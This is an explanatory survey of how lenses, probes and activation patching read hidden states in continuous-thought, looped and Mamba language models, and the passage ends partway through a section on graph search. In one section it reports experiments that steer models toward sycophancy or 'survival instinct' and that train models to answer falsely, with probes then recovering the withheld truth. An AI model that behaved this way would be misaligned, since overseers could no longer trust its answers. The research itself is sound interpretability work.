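# What interpretability has recovered from continuous thoughts and state-space model states

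## Latent states and the tools for reading them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To produce each token, the network computes vectors, long lists of numbers that hold whatever it has worked out about the text so far. Interpretability research tries to establish what those vectors contain. Many models write out their intermediate steps before they answer, which helps researchers. Some newer designs leave those steps in the vectors, an approach usually called latent reasoning. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes its attraction as freeing the model from having to verbalize every intermediate step. Researchers then can't check the unwritten steps by reading the output.

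A small problem shows the difference. A courier leaves a depot at nine o'clock with a parcel for a clinic. One road runs from the depot to a bridge (5 minutes) and on to a mill (10 minutes), where it ends. Another runs to a market (10 minutes). From the market, one road runs to a school (5 minutes), where it ends, and another runs to a station (15 minutes). The clinic is 20 minutes beyond the station. When does the courier arrive?

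A model with an explicit chain of thought, which reasons in ordinary tokens, might write "market at 9:10, station at 9:25, clinic at 9:45." The model then takes these times as input, and a person can read them and spot a mistake. A latent model outputs only "9:45." If it computed the station time, that time existed as a pattern across thousands of unlabelled numbers.

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares the capacity of written tokens and hidden states. A token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 40,960. It is much harder to determine how much of that capacity a trained model uses.

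### Three carriers and their update rules

Most current language models are transformers. Each token enters as a vector, and each layer in turn adds to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, outputs a token, and uses that token as the next input.

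Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, cut out the token. Their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), takes the vector that comes out of the last layer and feeds it straight back in:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{TF}(h_1, \dots, h_t)$$

TF is the whole transformer. The terms on the right are the inputs at all earlier positions, first the embedded tokens of the question and then the vectors fed back so far. Each vector fed back is a continuous thought. After a set number of thoughts, the model returns to ordinary tokens and answers. Hao and colleagues train it by replacing written steps with thoughts in stages. They score it only on the remaining text, so training doesn't push a thought to resemble the sentence it replaced. Three thoughts might replace the courier's three lines, but we would need an experiment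 to tell whether the second one means "station, 9:25".

A thought need not even settle on one road. Zhu and Hao (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, constructed a transformer in which a single continuous thought encodes several branches of a search together, where a written chain has to pick one. Their word for this is superposition: one vector holding several candidate next steps at once. (Interpretability researchers also use the word for many features that share few dimensions, which is a different matter.)

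Looped models leave the sequence of inputs alone and repeat layers instead. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters, Huginn. It computes each prediction as follows:

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The prelude P turns the input tokens into vectors. The state s starts as random noise, and the recurrent block R updates it r times, receiving the input e on every pass. The coda C then turns the final state into probabilities for the next token. Huginn has two layers in the prelude, four in the block and two in the coda. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) unrolls these into 2 + 4r + 2 layers, so 32 passes give 132 layers of computation from 8 sets of weights. A looped model could in principle work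 out the market on an early pass and the station on a later one, before it emits the first character of the answer.

State-space models such as Mamba differ in how they keep the past. A transformer stores vectors for every earlier token and consults them through a mechanism called attention, so its memory grows with the text. A state-space layer has a memory of fixed size, the recurrent state, and updates it at every token. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, the work that introduced Mamba-2, give the rule:

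$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

The layer's input is x, its state is h, and its output is y. A sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, B sets where the new input goes in the state, and C sets what the layer reads out. All three depend on the current token, so the model can store one word and ignore the next.

In Mamba-2, A comes down to a single number α between 0 and 1 for each head, a head being one of several parallel units in a layer. Unrolling the rule shows what the state then is:

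$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} (\alpha_t \alpha_{t-1} \cdots \alpha_{s+1})\, B_s x_s$$

The state is the sum of everything the layer has written, with each item reduced by all the decay factors applied since. If the decay factor α stays at 0.9, an item shrinks to under 1% of its original size after 44 tokens; at 0.999, about 96% remains. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mamba-3* that one input-dependent step size controls both decay and writing. A large step clears old content faster and writes the current token more strongly, while a small step leaves the state nearly unchanged. A head with 64 channels and a state size of 128 holds 8,192 numbers regardless of text length, so items from a long text have to overlap.

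The rule for updating the state has changed with each generation of Mamba. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) explains that in Mamba-1 each coordinate decays at its own rate, in Mamba-2 all the coordinates of a head decay together, and in Mamba-3 pairs of coordinates rotate as they decay. The rotation helps with tasks that need a running tally. Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-3 solves synthetic arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 does no better than guessing. Rotation may also make the state harder to read, since a stored item can point in one direction at one token and in another a few tokens later. Lahoti and colleagues also list several large hybrid models that mix attention with Mamba-2 layers or with Gated DeltaNet, a linear-attention layer whose "delta rule" corrects a stored value instead of only adding to it.

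A Mamba model also has a residual stream, which *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) distinguishes from the compressed state. The two are easy to confuse, but a result about the residual stream concerns what the layers are passing on at the current token, while the recurrent state can hold an item for hundreds of tokens without affecting the output, until a token arrives whose C reads it out.

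### Lenses: reading a vector as words

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, set it out formally. Each layer adds an update to the vector, so the final output depends on the vector at layer ℓ plus all the updates still to come. The lens sets those updates to zero and applies the output matrix W at once:

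$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model applies anyway. The lens produces a ranked list of words. If "25" tops the list halfway through the network, the vector there already points towards the word "25" in the coordinates that the output uses. The lens requires no additional training, so it cannot have learned the answer from the researcher.

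The logit lens often fails, though. In two of the models that Belrose and colleagues tried, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next one. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some words over others by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small model and one many times its size differed by 0.0068 bits. Layers use somewhat different coordinates, but the logit lens reads them all in the last layer's coordinates. An unreadable list of words is therefore poor evidence that a vector contains no information.

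The tuned lens corrects for the drift with a small learned translation for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

(This A is unrelated to the A in the state-space rule.) Belrose and colleagues fit the matrix and the offset so that the decoded distribution comes as close as possible to the model's own final output. They use no human labels, which removes one way for researchers to fool themselves. In a causal check, they deleted the directions the lens relied on most and found that these tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model too. But the training target is the next token, so a lens that learns to predict "9:45" from a middle layer may well not show the 25 minutes on which the answer depends.

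A newer variant widens the target. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures how a small change to a vector at layer ℓ would alter the final-layer vectors at the current position and all later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

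The top words are those that the vector makes the model more likely, on average, to produce at some point, even if it never does. While one model counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

How well these tools transfer depends on the kind of latent state. A continuous thought comes from the last layer, so the logit lens skips no layers, and the list it returns shows what the model would have put into words at that point. Hao and colleagues note that one can still compute this list for probing, though training never required it to make sense. For Huginn, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* pairs the logit lens with a "coda lens", which first sends the state through the model's own final layers. The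 recurrent state of a Mamba layer does not fit the output matrix, so its contents have to pass through C and the rest of the layer before a lens can be applied.

### Linear probes, and why they find too much

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on hidden vectors to predict a labelled quantity z:

$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{softmax}(Uh + c)$$

To train a probe for the courier example, one would generate a few thousand problems with different road times, record a hidden vector from each, and label it with the minutes elapsed at the station. One would then fit U and c on most of the problems and test them on the rest. Unlike a lens, a probe works on any vector of fixed size, including a recurrent state, and the quantity it predicts doesn't have to be a word.

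High probe accuracy shows that the label can be predicted from the vector. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews why this shows less than it seems to. The first problem is that the probe itself learns. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word type a random label and trained probes to predict it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing. The 26-point difference is the probe's selectivity, which is fairer to report than the 97.2% accuracy.

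A probe can also recover information that a model doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe on the simplest of these models still distinguished past from present tense with 82.2% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. On a model trained on mixed tenses, it scored 82.4%. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a further comparison, starting with random vectors instead lowered accuracy from about 84% to 60%. The probe was a small neural network rather than a linear one, but this does not change the conclusion.

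In arithmetic tasks, a probe can also report a sum that the model never computed. If a vector holds the two road times, 10 and 15, simply because they were in the question, a linear probe can add them itself and report 25 with excellent accuracy. The obvious control is to train the same probe on vectors from before the supposed computation, or from a copy of the model with random weights, and count only the improvement over that baseline.

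A failed probe is also weak evidence that a property is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes the current understanding that such a failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researcher took the vector. The property may still be present a layer higher, or in a form that no linear map can extract.

### Activation patching

To learn whether the model uses something, one has to change it and watch the output. Activation patching does this by copying a hidden vector from one run into another. The version *PatchLens* (2026) describes for non-specialists takes two prompts and three runs: a source run, a target run, and a repeat of the target run with one vector replaced by its counterpart from the source run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is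 in". If copying one layer's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that output carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

How much the result shows depends on the choice of prompts. Suppose the source is the courier problem, in which the courier reaches the station after 25 minutes and arrives at 9:45. In the target, the road to the station takes 25 minutes and the last leg takes 30, so the courier reaches the station after 35 minutes and arrives at 10:05. The vector that supposedly holds the running total is then copied from the source run into the target run. If it does hold the total, the target run should add its own last leg to it, 25 + 30, and output 9:55, which neither original run produces. If the output is 9:45, the vector held the finished answer. Checking only whether the output changed would not distinguish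 these two cases.

Copying from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the information was elsewhere, but this does not always follow. In a toy circuit described by Heimersheim and Nanda, restoring component A alone does nothing if the output needs both A and B, even though A is essential, and corrupting A alone does nothing if either one suffices. Real networks also contain backup components that compensate when another fails, and in one case they restored about 70% of the lost effect.

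A positive patching result applies only to the difference between the two prompts used. A patch late in the network also carries over everything computed upstream of it. This problem is especially severe for recurrent states, because copying a whole state transfers the layer's entire record of the text. The answer will very likely change, but the researcher will learn little about which quantity changed it. A more precise experiment changes the state only along the direction that a probe has linked to the quantity.

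### Levels of recovery

Papers in this literature tend to conflate three claims about a hidden quantity that need different evidence. A quantity is *decodable* if a lens or a probe can extract it from the vector better than a proper control can. It is *causally used* if changing it in the vector changes the output as its supposed role predicts. A researcher can *find it without knowing the answer* if the method yields it before anyone specifies what to look for.

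Experiments leave out the last condition more often than any other. The experimenter usually has a gold trace, the known correct sequence of steps, and checks the decoded words against it. Six continuous thoughts with ten top words each give sixty chances for "25" to appear, so a match is weaker evidence than it seems to someone looking for it. Without the trace, the experimenter couldn't tell which of the sixty words mattered. Training a probe takes even more prior knowledge. To train one for the minutes at the station, a researcher must already suspect that the model computes them and must have thousands of correct labels. Lenses need no labels, but they can return only what the vocabulary has a word for.

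Establishing one of these claims does not always establish another. Patching can show that a vector affects the model's output even when nobody can read the vector, and a lens can produce an unexpected word that has no causal role.

### From intermediate values to objectives

What a researcher recovers matters as much as how firmly, and here the courier is useful once more.

| Term | Meaning | In the courier problem |
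|---|---|---|
| Intermediate value | A partial result on the way to the answer | 25 minutes elapsed at the station |
| Search frontier | The places a search has just reached and may expand next | Bridge and market after one step; mill, school and station after two |
| Subgoal | A state to bring about on the way to something else | Be at the station |
| Plan | An ordered series of steps | Market, then station, then clinic |
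| Objective | What the system keeps steering towards across many steps | The parcel reaches the clinic |

A single decoded word can fit several rows. "Station" might be a frontier location that the model is about to discard, a subgoal, or an echo of the question. We can tell these apart by comparing what we would expect to see in each case. A frontier should contain the mill and the school at the same time. A subgoal should influence the steps that lead to it and disappear once the courier arrives.

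The objective is the hardest to identify because it is visible mainly when circumstances change. Suppose the road from the market to the station closes and a new one opens from the mill to the clinic. The plan becomes bridge, mill, clinic. The station is no longer a subgoal, every intermediate value is different, and only the destination stays the same. On the original map, a courier who wanted to deliver the parcel would take the same roads in the same order as one who wanted to inspect every stop on the way to the clinic, so even a perfect decoding of the plan would not distinguish them. Evidence for an objective would be a part of the state that persists when plans change, recurs on other maps, and sends the courier somewhere else when a researcher alters it.

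Even that would be a modest finding, since "clinic" is in the question and a probe could pick it up from there. The more interesting case is an objective that no prompt contains and for which the researcher has neither a gold trace nor a label.

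## 2024: first readings of Mamba and RWKV

When Mamba appeared in December 2023, researchers had developed most of their interpretability tools on transformers. In 2024, several groups tested which of those tools also worked on recurrent models. Their results are dated, since Mamba has been redesigned twice and the largest model they tested had 7 billion parameters. But one difficulty they ran into remains, because the standard tools read the vectors passed from layer to layer, while a recurrent model keeps its memory of the text in a state that each layer updates at every token.

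### Steering, lenses and withheld answers

In April 2024, Paulo and colleagues tried three interpretability techniques developed for transformers on Mamba and on RWKV, a recurrent architecture that uses a form of linear attention. They compared Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same text, and RWKV-v5 7b with Llama-2-7b-chat. They first fine-tuned every model on conversations except Llama, which was already a chat model.

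The first technique, contrastive activation addition, changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. To compute that vector, Paulo and colleagues used two-option questions about seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and survival instinct. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Each question comes in two copies, one ending with the answer that exhibits the behaviour and the other with the opposite answer. The steering vector at layer ℓ is the difference between the average activations at the answer letter:

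$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{opposite}]$$

The experimenter scales it, usually by a factor between −3 and 3, and adds it while the model runs.

Steering had modest effects in both architectures. It changed the probability of a survival-instinct answer in Mamba by at most 0.15, and the probability of a hallucinated answer in BTLM by at most 0.2. It hardly affected sycophancy or refusal. RWKV responded less than Llama on some behaviours, but more consistently from layer to layer. These figures are on the high side because Paulo and colleagues picked the most responsive layer for each scaling factor.

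They then did the same subtraction on the recurrent state, which no transformer has. *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025), the published version of the study, specifies that each Mamba block has two such states. One belongs to a short convolution, a filter over the last few tokens, and the other to the state-space model itself. Adding the resulting vector to the state changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two. The effects probably overlap, because a change to the residual stream also changes what the layers write into the state.

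The effect of state steering also lasts. Ordinary steering adds a vector at every token the model generates. Paulo and colleagues added theirs to RWKV's state only once, just before the model replied to a request for a story about dogs. They had computed the vector from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English", and the story came out in French. This is good evidence that the state can hold something like an instruction and carry it forward, and that the model acts on it. But the experimenters wrote to the state rather than reading it, and they knew what their vector meant only because they had chosen the two prompts. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models* (2026) later used steering to improve performance, and reports a rise from 84% to 92% for Mamba on a test of retrieving a fact from a long text.

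The second technique was the tuned lens, which Paulo and colleagues trained for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4. As in transformers, it predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba, however, both lenses mostly return the input tokens at the earliest layers, because the model uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into tokens. If "station" is the top prediction at those layers, it is probably repeated from the question.

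The third technique is meant to recover a correct answer that the model doesn't give. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven two-way classification tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob. They trained linear probes on easy Alice prompts and tested them on hard Bob prompts. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

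| Probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| The same, trained on Alice and Bob prompts together | 0.54 | 0.54 |

So the probes could often recover the truth when the model answered falsely, and they did at least as well on Mamba as on the transformer. Scores varied widely across tasks, though. On Mamba, the difference-in-means probe scored 0.98 on sentiment and 0.73 on addition, but 0.49 on modular arithmetic and 0.52 on squaring. A detector that used the probe outputs from all layers to flag hard Bob prompts as abnormal scored 0.82 on Mamba and 0.85 on BTLM.

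The last two rows of the table concern what an experimenter must know beforehand. Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, but it worked only when the researchers trained it solely on prompts where they knew the model was honest. Contrastive representation clustering, another label-free method, dropped much less on Mamba, from 0.71 to 0.69. All of these probes read the residual stream, and nobody tested whether the recurrent state also held the true answer.

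### Othello and chess

Board games offer a cleaner test because the experimenter can compute the exact position after every move. Researchers had already trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and used probes to recover the board from its activations. When they edited the board inside the network, it played moves that were legal on the edited board. In 2024, Torres applied this experiment to Mamba in a project called Othello Mamba, using linear probes to identify what the model could do (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*).

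*Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, a hobbyist project by HaileyStormC, did something similar. It compared a Mamba model with a transformer, each with 50 million parameters and trained on the text of Lichess games. The Mamba model won more often throughout training. HaileyStormC then trained linear probes at each layer on 14,000 games and tested them on 5,000 more. One probe predicted the material balance, which counts a pawn as one point and a knight or bishop as three. Another predicted the strength of the position as judged by the chess engine lc0. The material probe was accurate at most layers and stages of the game, and HaileyStormC concluded that the model tracks position strength effectively and probably the pieces too.

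These probes showed what could be decoded from the activations at each layer. A causal test gave a weaker result. HaileyStormC took the model's average activations from games it had won, subtracted its average activations from games it had lost, and added the difference during play. This helped slightly in some conditions and not in others. No quantity probed in 2024 is closer to an objective than position strength, since a player who wants to win steers towards strong positions. But a model that only predicts moves would also benefit from tracking it, because strong and weak positions call for different moves. The labels also came from lc0, so the probe could find only position strength as lc0 evaluates it.

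### Hidden attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf worked out how strongly each earlier token influences each output in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024). In a transformer, the attention weights roughly measure this. Mamba has no attention weights, but unrolling its update rule gives a matrix of the same shape.

Take a single channel, one of the many parallel streams of numbers in a layer, and let the state start at zero. After three tokens we have

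$$h_1 = B_1 x_1$$
$$h_2 = A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2$$
$$h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3$$

The output is the state multiplied by C, so in general

$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} C_t\,(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j\, x_j$$

The coefficient of x_j is the hidden attention weight from output t to input j. When j equals t, the product of the A terms is 1 because nothing has decayed yet.

Now put in numbers. Let the inputs be 4, 5 and 1, let B be 1, 0.2 and 1, let A₂ be 0.9 and A₃ be 0.5, and let C be 1 throughout. The state goes from 4 to 0.9 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.6, and then to 0.5 × 4.6 + 1 = 3.3. The weights are

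$$\tilde{\alpha} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.45 & 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row gives the third output: 0.45 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 3.3, as it should.

The map shows that the layer gave the second token almost no weight, although it was the largest input. The map is slightly misleading about the other two tokens, because the third has more than twice the weight of the first, but the first contributed 1.8 of the 3.3 and the third only 1. Measuring influence requires multiplying each weight by its input.

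The map doesn't show what the state contains, because its weights are computed from A, B and C, not from the state. If we hold the coefficients fixed, inputs of 2, 14 and 1 give the same matrix and the same final state of 3.3. (In a real Mamba the coefficients would change with the inputs.) If C₃ were 0, the bottom row would be all zeros, but the state would still be 3.3 and could affect the output at a later token. For the courier, such a map might show that the answer depended on the tokens for the two road times, but not whether the state held the times separately or already held their sum, 25.

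Using the map in practice also means discarding detail. Each channel has one matrix per coordinate of its state, and Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer has about 100 times as many matrices as a transformer layer, multiplied again by the state size. To get a single heatmap, they averaged over channels and multiplied the results across layers. They developed the method mainly on image models, where it highlights the patches that mattered for a classification, and it scored about as well as the equivalent maps for transformers. In text, the convolution also mixes neighbouring tokens before they reach the state-space model, so "input j" is not purely token j. MambaLRP and LaTIM, two later attribution methods for Mamba, also trace outputs back to input tokens rather than decode the state.

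### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used activation patching to find where Mamba-2.8b recalls a fact, with the transformer Pythia-2.8b for comparison. Given "Michael Jordan professionally played", the model predicts basketball; with Pelé as the subject, it predicts soccer. They copied one vector at a time from the Jordan run into the Pelé run and measured how much of the lost probability of "basketball" came back:

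$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Across 400 facts, patching Mamba had the most effect at two sites, as it does in transformers: the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Patching the last prompt token had almost no effect up to layer 46 and restored the answer completely after that. The output of the state-space component mattered only at the late site, much like attention in a transformer. Unlike a transformer, whose feed-forward blocks specialize in the early site, Mamba had no component that did so.

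Sharma and colleagues also edited facts in the weights using ROME, which makes a small change to one weight matrix so that, for example, the model names England as the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron. An edit should still hold when the prompt is reworded, and it should not change which countries the model names for other people. They tried 2,000 edits at each layer on three matrices of the Mamba block. Edits to all three worked over a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the matrix that writes the block's output to the residual stream worked best.

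"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba" traces how a fact moves between tokens. With attention, this can be done by cutting the connection from one token to another. In Mamba, the convolution and the nonlinearity after it make it hard to remove one token's trace from a single later position, so the paper replaces the token's input to the recurrent path with an average, which hides it from all later tokens at once. Hiding the subject lowered the probability of the answer most in the first layers and again around layers 43 to 48, so the model apparently carries the subject forward through the recurrent path there. Hiding the other tokens, which specify the relation, in the early-middle layers lowered that probability by up to half.

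These experiments show that the fact travels through the recurrent path, but Sharma and colleagues patched only the inputs and outputs of the state-space component, not the state itself. In a final test, they replaced the model's computation from subject to answer with a single linear map for each relation. These maps retrieved more than half the facts for only 10 of 26 relations (11 in Pythia), leaving much of the computation's structure unexplained.

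### Following a name into the state

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso came closest to examining the recurrent state itself. They studied a 370-million-parameter Mamba with 48 layers on prompts that stop just before a name. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, then Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to a person the model must name, who is Lucas. The model gets about 96% of these prompts right. In this kind of work, a circuit is the smallest set of connections in the network that can still do the task.

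Layer 39 was a bottleneck. Replacing its input with the input from a prompt containing a different name disrupted the answer, as did deleting its output. Layer 0 looked just as important on these two tests, so the researchers ran a third. They stopped every layer from passing task-relevant information between tokens, then restored layers one at a time until accuracy returned to about 90%. Every minimal set of restored layers included layers 39 and 15, but only 18% included layer 0. Layer 39 was always restored first. The researchers left layer 15 for future work.

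They then tried to control which name the model output. For each name and position, they averaged 50 to 100 of the vectors that enter the state-space model in layer 39. They took these vectors one token after the name, because that layer's convolution shifts information about the name forward by one token. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages taken at any of the first three name positions also worked at the other two, but they worked much less well for the repeated names in the second sentence, so the model represents a second mention differently.

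Ensign and Garriga-Alonso took this as evidence that layer 39 stores names linearly in its state. It is strong evidence that the layer's input encodes names linearly and that the model uses them, but weaker evidence about the state. B, C and the step size all depend on the same input, so changing the name also changes how the layer writes it to the state, keeps it there and reads it out.

Two smaller experiments did involve the state. The first compared what each token writes into the state with the state at other positions, and found a distinct pattern one token after each name. The paper warns against relying on this because it is only a correlation. The second replaced the whole state of layer 39, one position at a time, with the state from a prompt in which one name was different. The replacement affected the answer at positions from one token after the changed name to the end of the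 prompt. Over that stretch, then, the state holds the information that distinguishes the two names, and the model needs it. But replacing the whole state doesn't show which of its numbers encode the name, or whether anyone could read "Lucas" from them without already knowing the names in the prompt.

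## 2024–2025: continuous thoughts as a parallel search

The Mamba experiments looked for single items in a model's vectors, such as a fact or a name. In December 2024, Hao and colleagues proposed that a single thought in Coconut, their continuous-thought method, can hold several candidate steps of a search, which the model explores in parallel. Over the next year, two theoretical papers explained how a small transformer could do this and why training might lead to it. Their account of what a continuous thought can contain is unusually exact, but it covers a tiny model and a cleanly defined problem.

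### Replacing written steps with vectors

Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small pretrained language model, on ordinary written solutions. They then trained it in stages. At stage k, they replaced the first k written steps with k × c continuous thoughts, where c is the number of thoughts per step. With c = 1, the courier's solution would lose "market at 9:10" at stage 1 and "station at 9:25" at stage 2. By stage 3, the model would produce three vectors and then write only the answer.

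The training signal flows back through all the thoughts because no step in the chain involves choosing a word. Training is slow, though, because an example with n thoughts needs n + 1 passes through the network, run one after another. At test time, the researchers start the thoughts right after the question and stop them after a fixed number. They also tried using a classifier to decide when to stop, and it worked about as well.

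To test planning, they built a dataset called ProsQA, in which made-up categories form a directed graph and each statement is an edge. One puzzle has 23 statements, including "Tom is a terpus", "Every terpus is a brimpus" and "Every brimpus is a lempus", and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Terpus and dumpus are one step from Tom. Fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus are two steps away, and yerpus and lempus are three steps away. No route leads from Tom to scrompus, so the answer is lempus.

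An average ProsQA puzzle has 23 nodes and 36 edges, and its shortest solution takes 3.8 steps. The generator adds one node at a time and links it to randomly chosen earlier nodes, favoring deep ones to make solutions longer. It also keeps the descendants of the two starting nodes largely apart and similar in number, so that a model can't pick the answer from the shape of the graph. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that ProsQA has 17,886 training puzzles and 500 test puzzles, and notes that the earlier work on breadth-first search in continuous thoughts all relied on it.

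Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with several other ways of training the same model, on ProsQA and on GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training method | ProsQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit chain of thought | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Answers only, no reasoning steps | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Coconut, trained directly at the last stage | 76.1 | 14.4 |
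| Same stages, no thoughts inserted | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Same stages, with identical "pause" tokens for thoughts | 96.6 | 24.1 |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat explicit chain of thought by almost 20 points while generating 14 tokens per puzzle instead of 49. The model that wrote out its steps often invented edges or followed a valid route to the wrong place. In one example, it reached a dead end and then wrote "Every yumpus is a rempus", which was not among the puzzle's statements. On GSM8k, explicit chain of thought beat Coconut by about 9 points.

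On ProsQA, a model that went through the same staged training without any thoughts scored 95.5%, so most of the improvement came from gradually removing the written steps. Hao and colleagues conclude that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on this task. The thoughts made more difference on GSM8k, where they added 10 to 12 points over the two controls in the last two rows.

### The case for a search

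A Coconut model can still write, so researchers could examine its reasoning by making it switch to words after one or two thoughts and recording how likely it was to name each category next. Names like "lempus" take several tokens, so they multiplied the tokens' probabilities. In a puzzle about someone called Alex, the most likely of Alex's immediate categories after one thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts, the most likely category was "rorpus", a child of "grimpus" and not of "lempus", at 0.87.

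A greedy search would have followed lempus. Hao and colleagues took the switch to another branch as a sign of something like breadth-first search, which explores every node at one distance before moving to the next. They interpreted the probabilities as estimates of how promising each node is. On the same puzzle, the model wrote out a path to an irrelevant node when they interrupted it after one thought, and the correct path when they interrupted it after two.

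Two measurements on the whole test set are consistent with this account. The second and third most likely nodes held a noticeable share of the probability after the first thought and a smaller share after the second. The model also separated good nodes from bad ones more sharply when the nodes were close to the ends of the graph. This suggests that delay might help because a node is easier to judge when little of the graph lies beyond it.

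However, any language model that is unsure of its next word spreads probability over several words. To search in parallel, the model must also expand several branches at the next step and use the result. The probabilities also show what the model would write if interrupted, which may differ from what it computes when left to finish. According to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), the probabilities do look like a tree search, but Hao and colleagues did not show that Coconut needs one to solve ProsQA. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch, while fine-tuned models like Hao and colleagues' kept almost all their accuracy without any continuous thoughts.

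### A vector that contains every reachable node

In May 2025, Zhu and Hao showed by construction that a transformer can search in this way. Their problem was graph reachability, in which the model is given a directed graph, a root r and two candidate destinations, and must decide which candidate can be reached from r. The prompt lists each edge as a source, a target and an end-of-edge marker. The two candidates come next, then a marker that starts the reasoning, then the root.

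Let u_v be the embedding of node v, the vector that stands for it at the input. Zhu and Hao assume that all embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Let V_c be the set of nodes reachable from r within c steps. Their central lemma is that there are weights for a two-layer transformer that make its c-th continuous thought exactly

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

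The inner product of the thought with a node's embedding shows whether the thought contains that node. It is 1/√|V_c| if the node is in the set and 0 if it isn't.

Each attention head in the first layer copies the token a fixed distance earlier when it is at one particular type of marker. Everywhere else, it attends to the start of the prompt and copies nothing. At every end-of-edge marker, two heads copy the edge's source and target into separate parts of the marker's vector. Other heads gather the two candidates at the reasoning marker.

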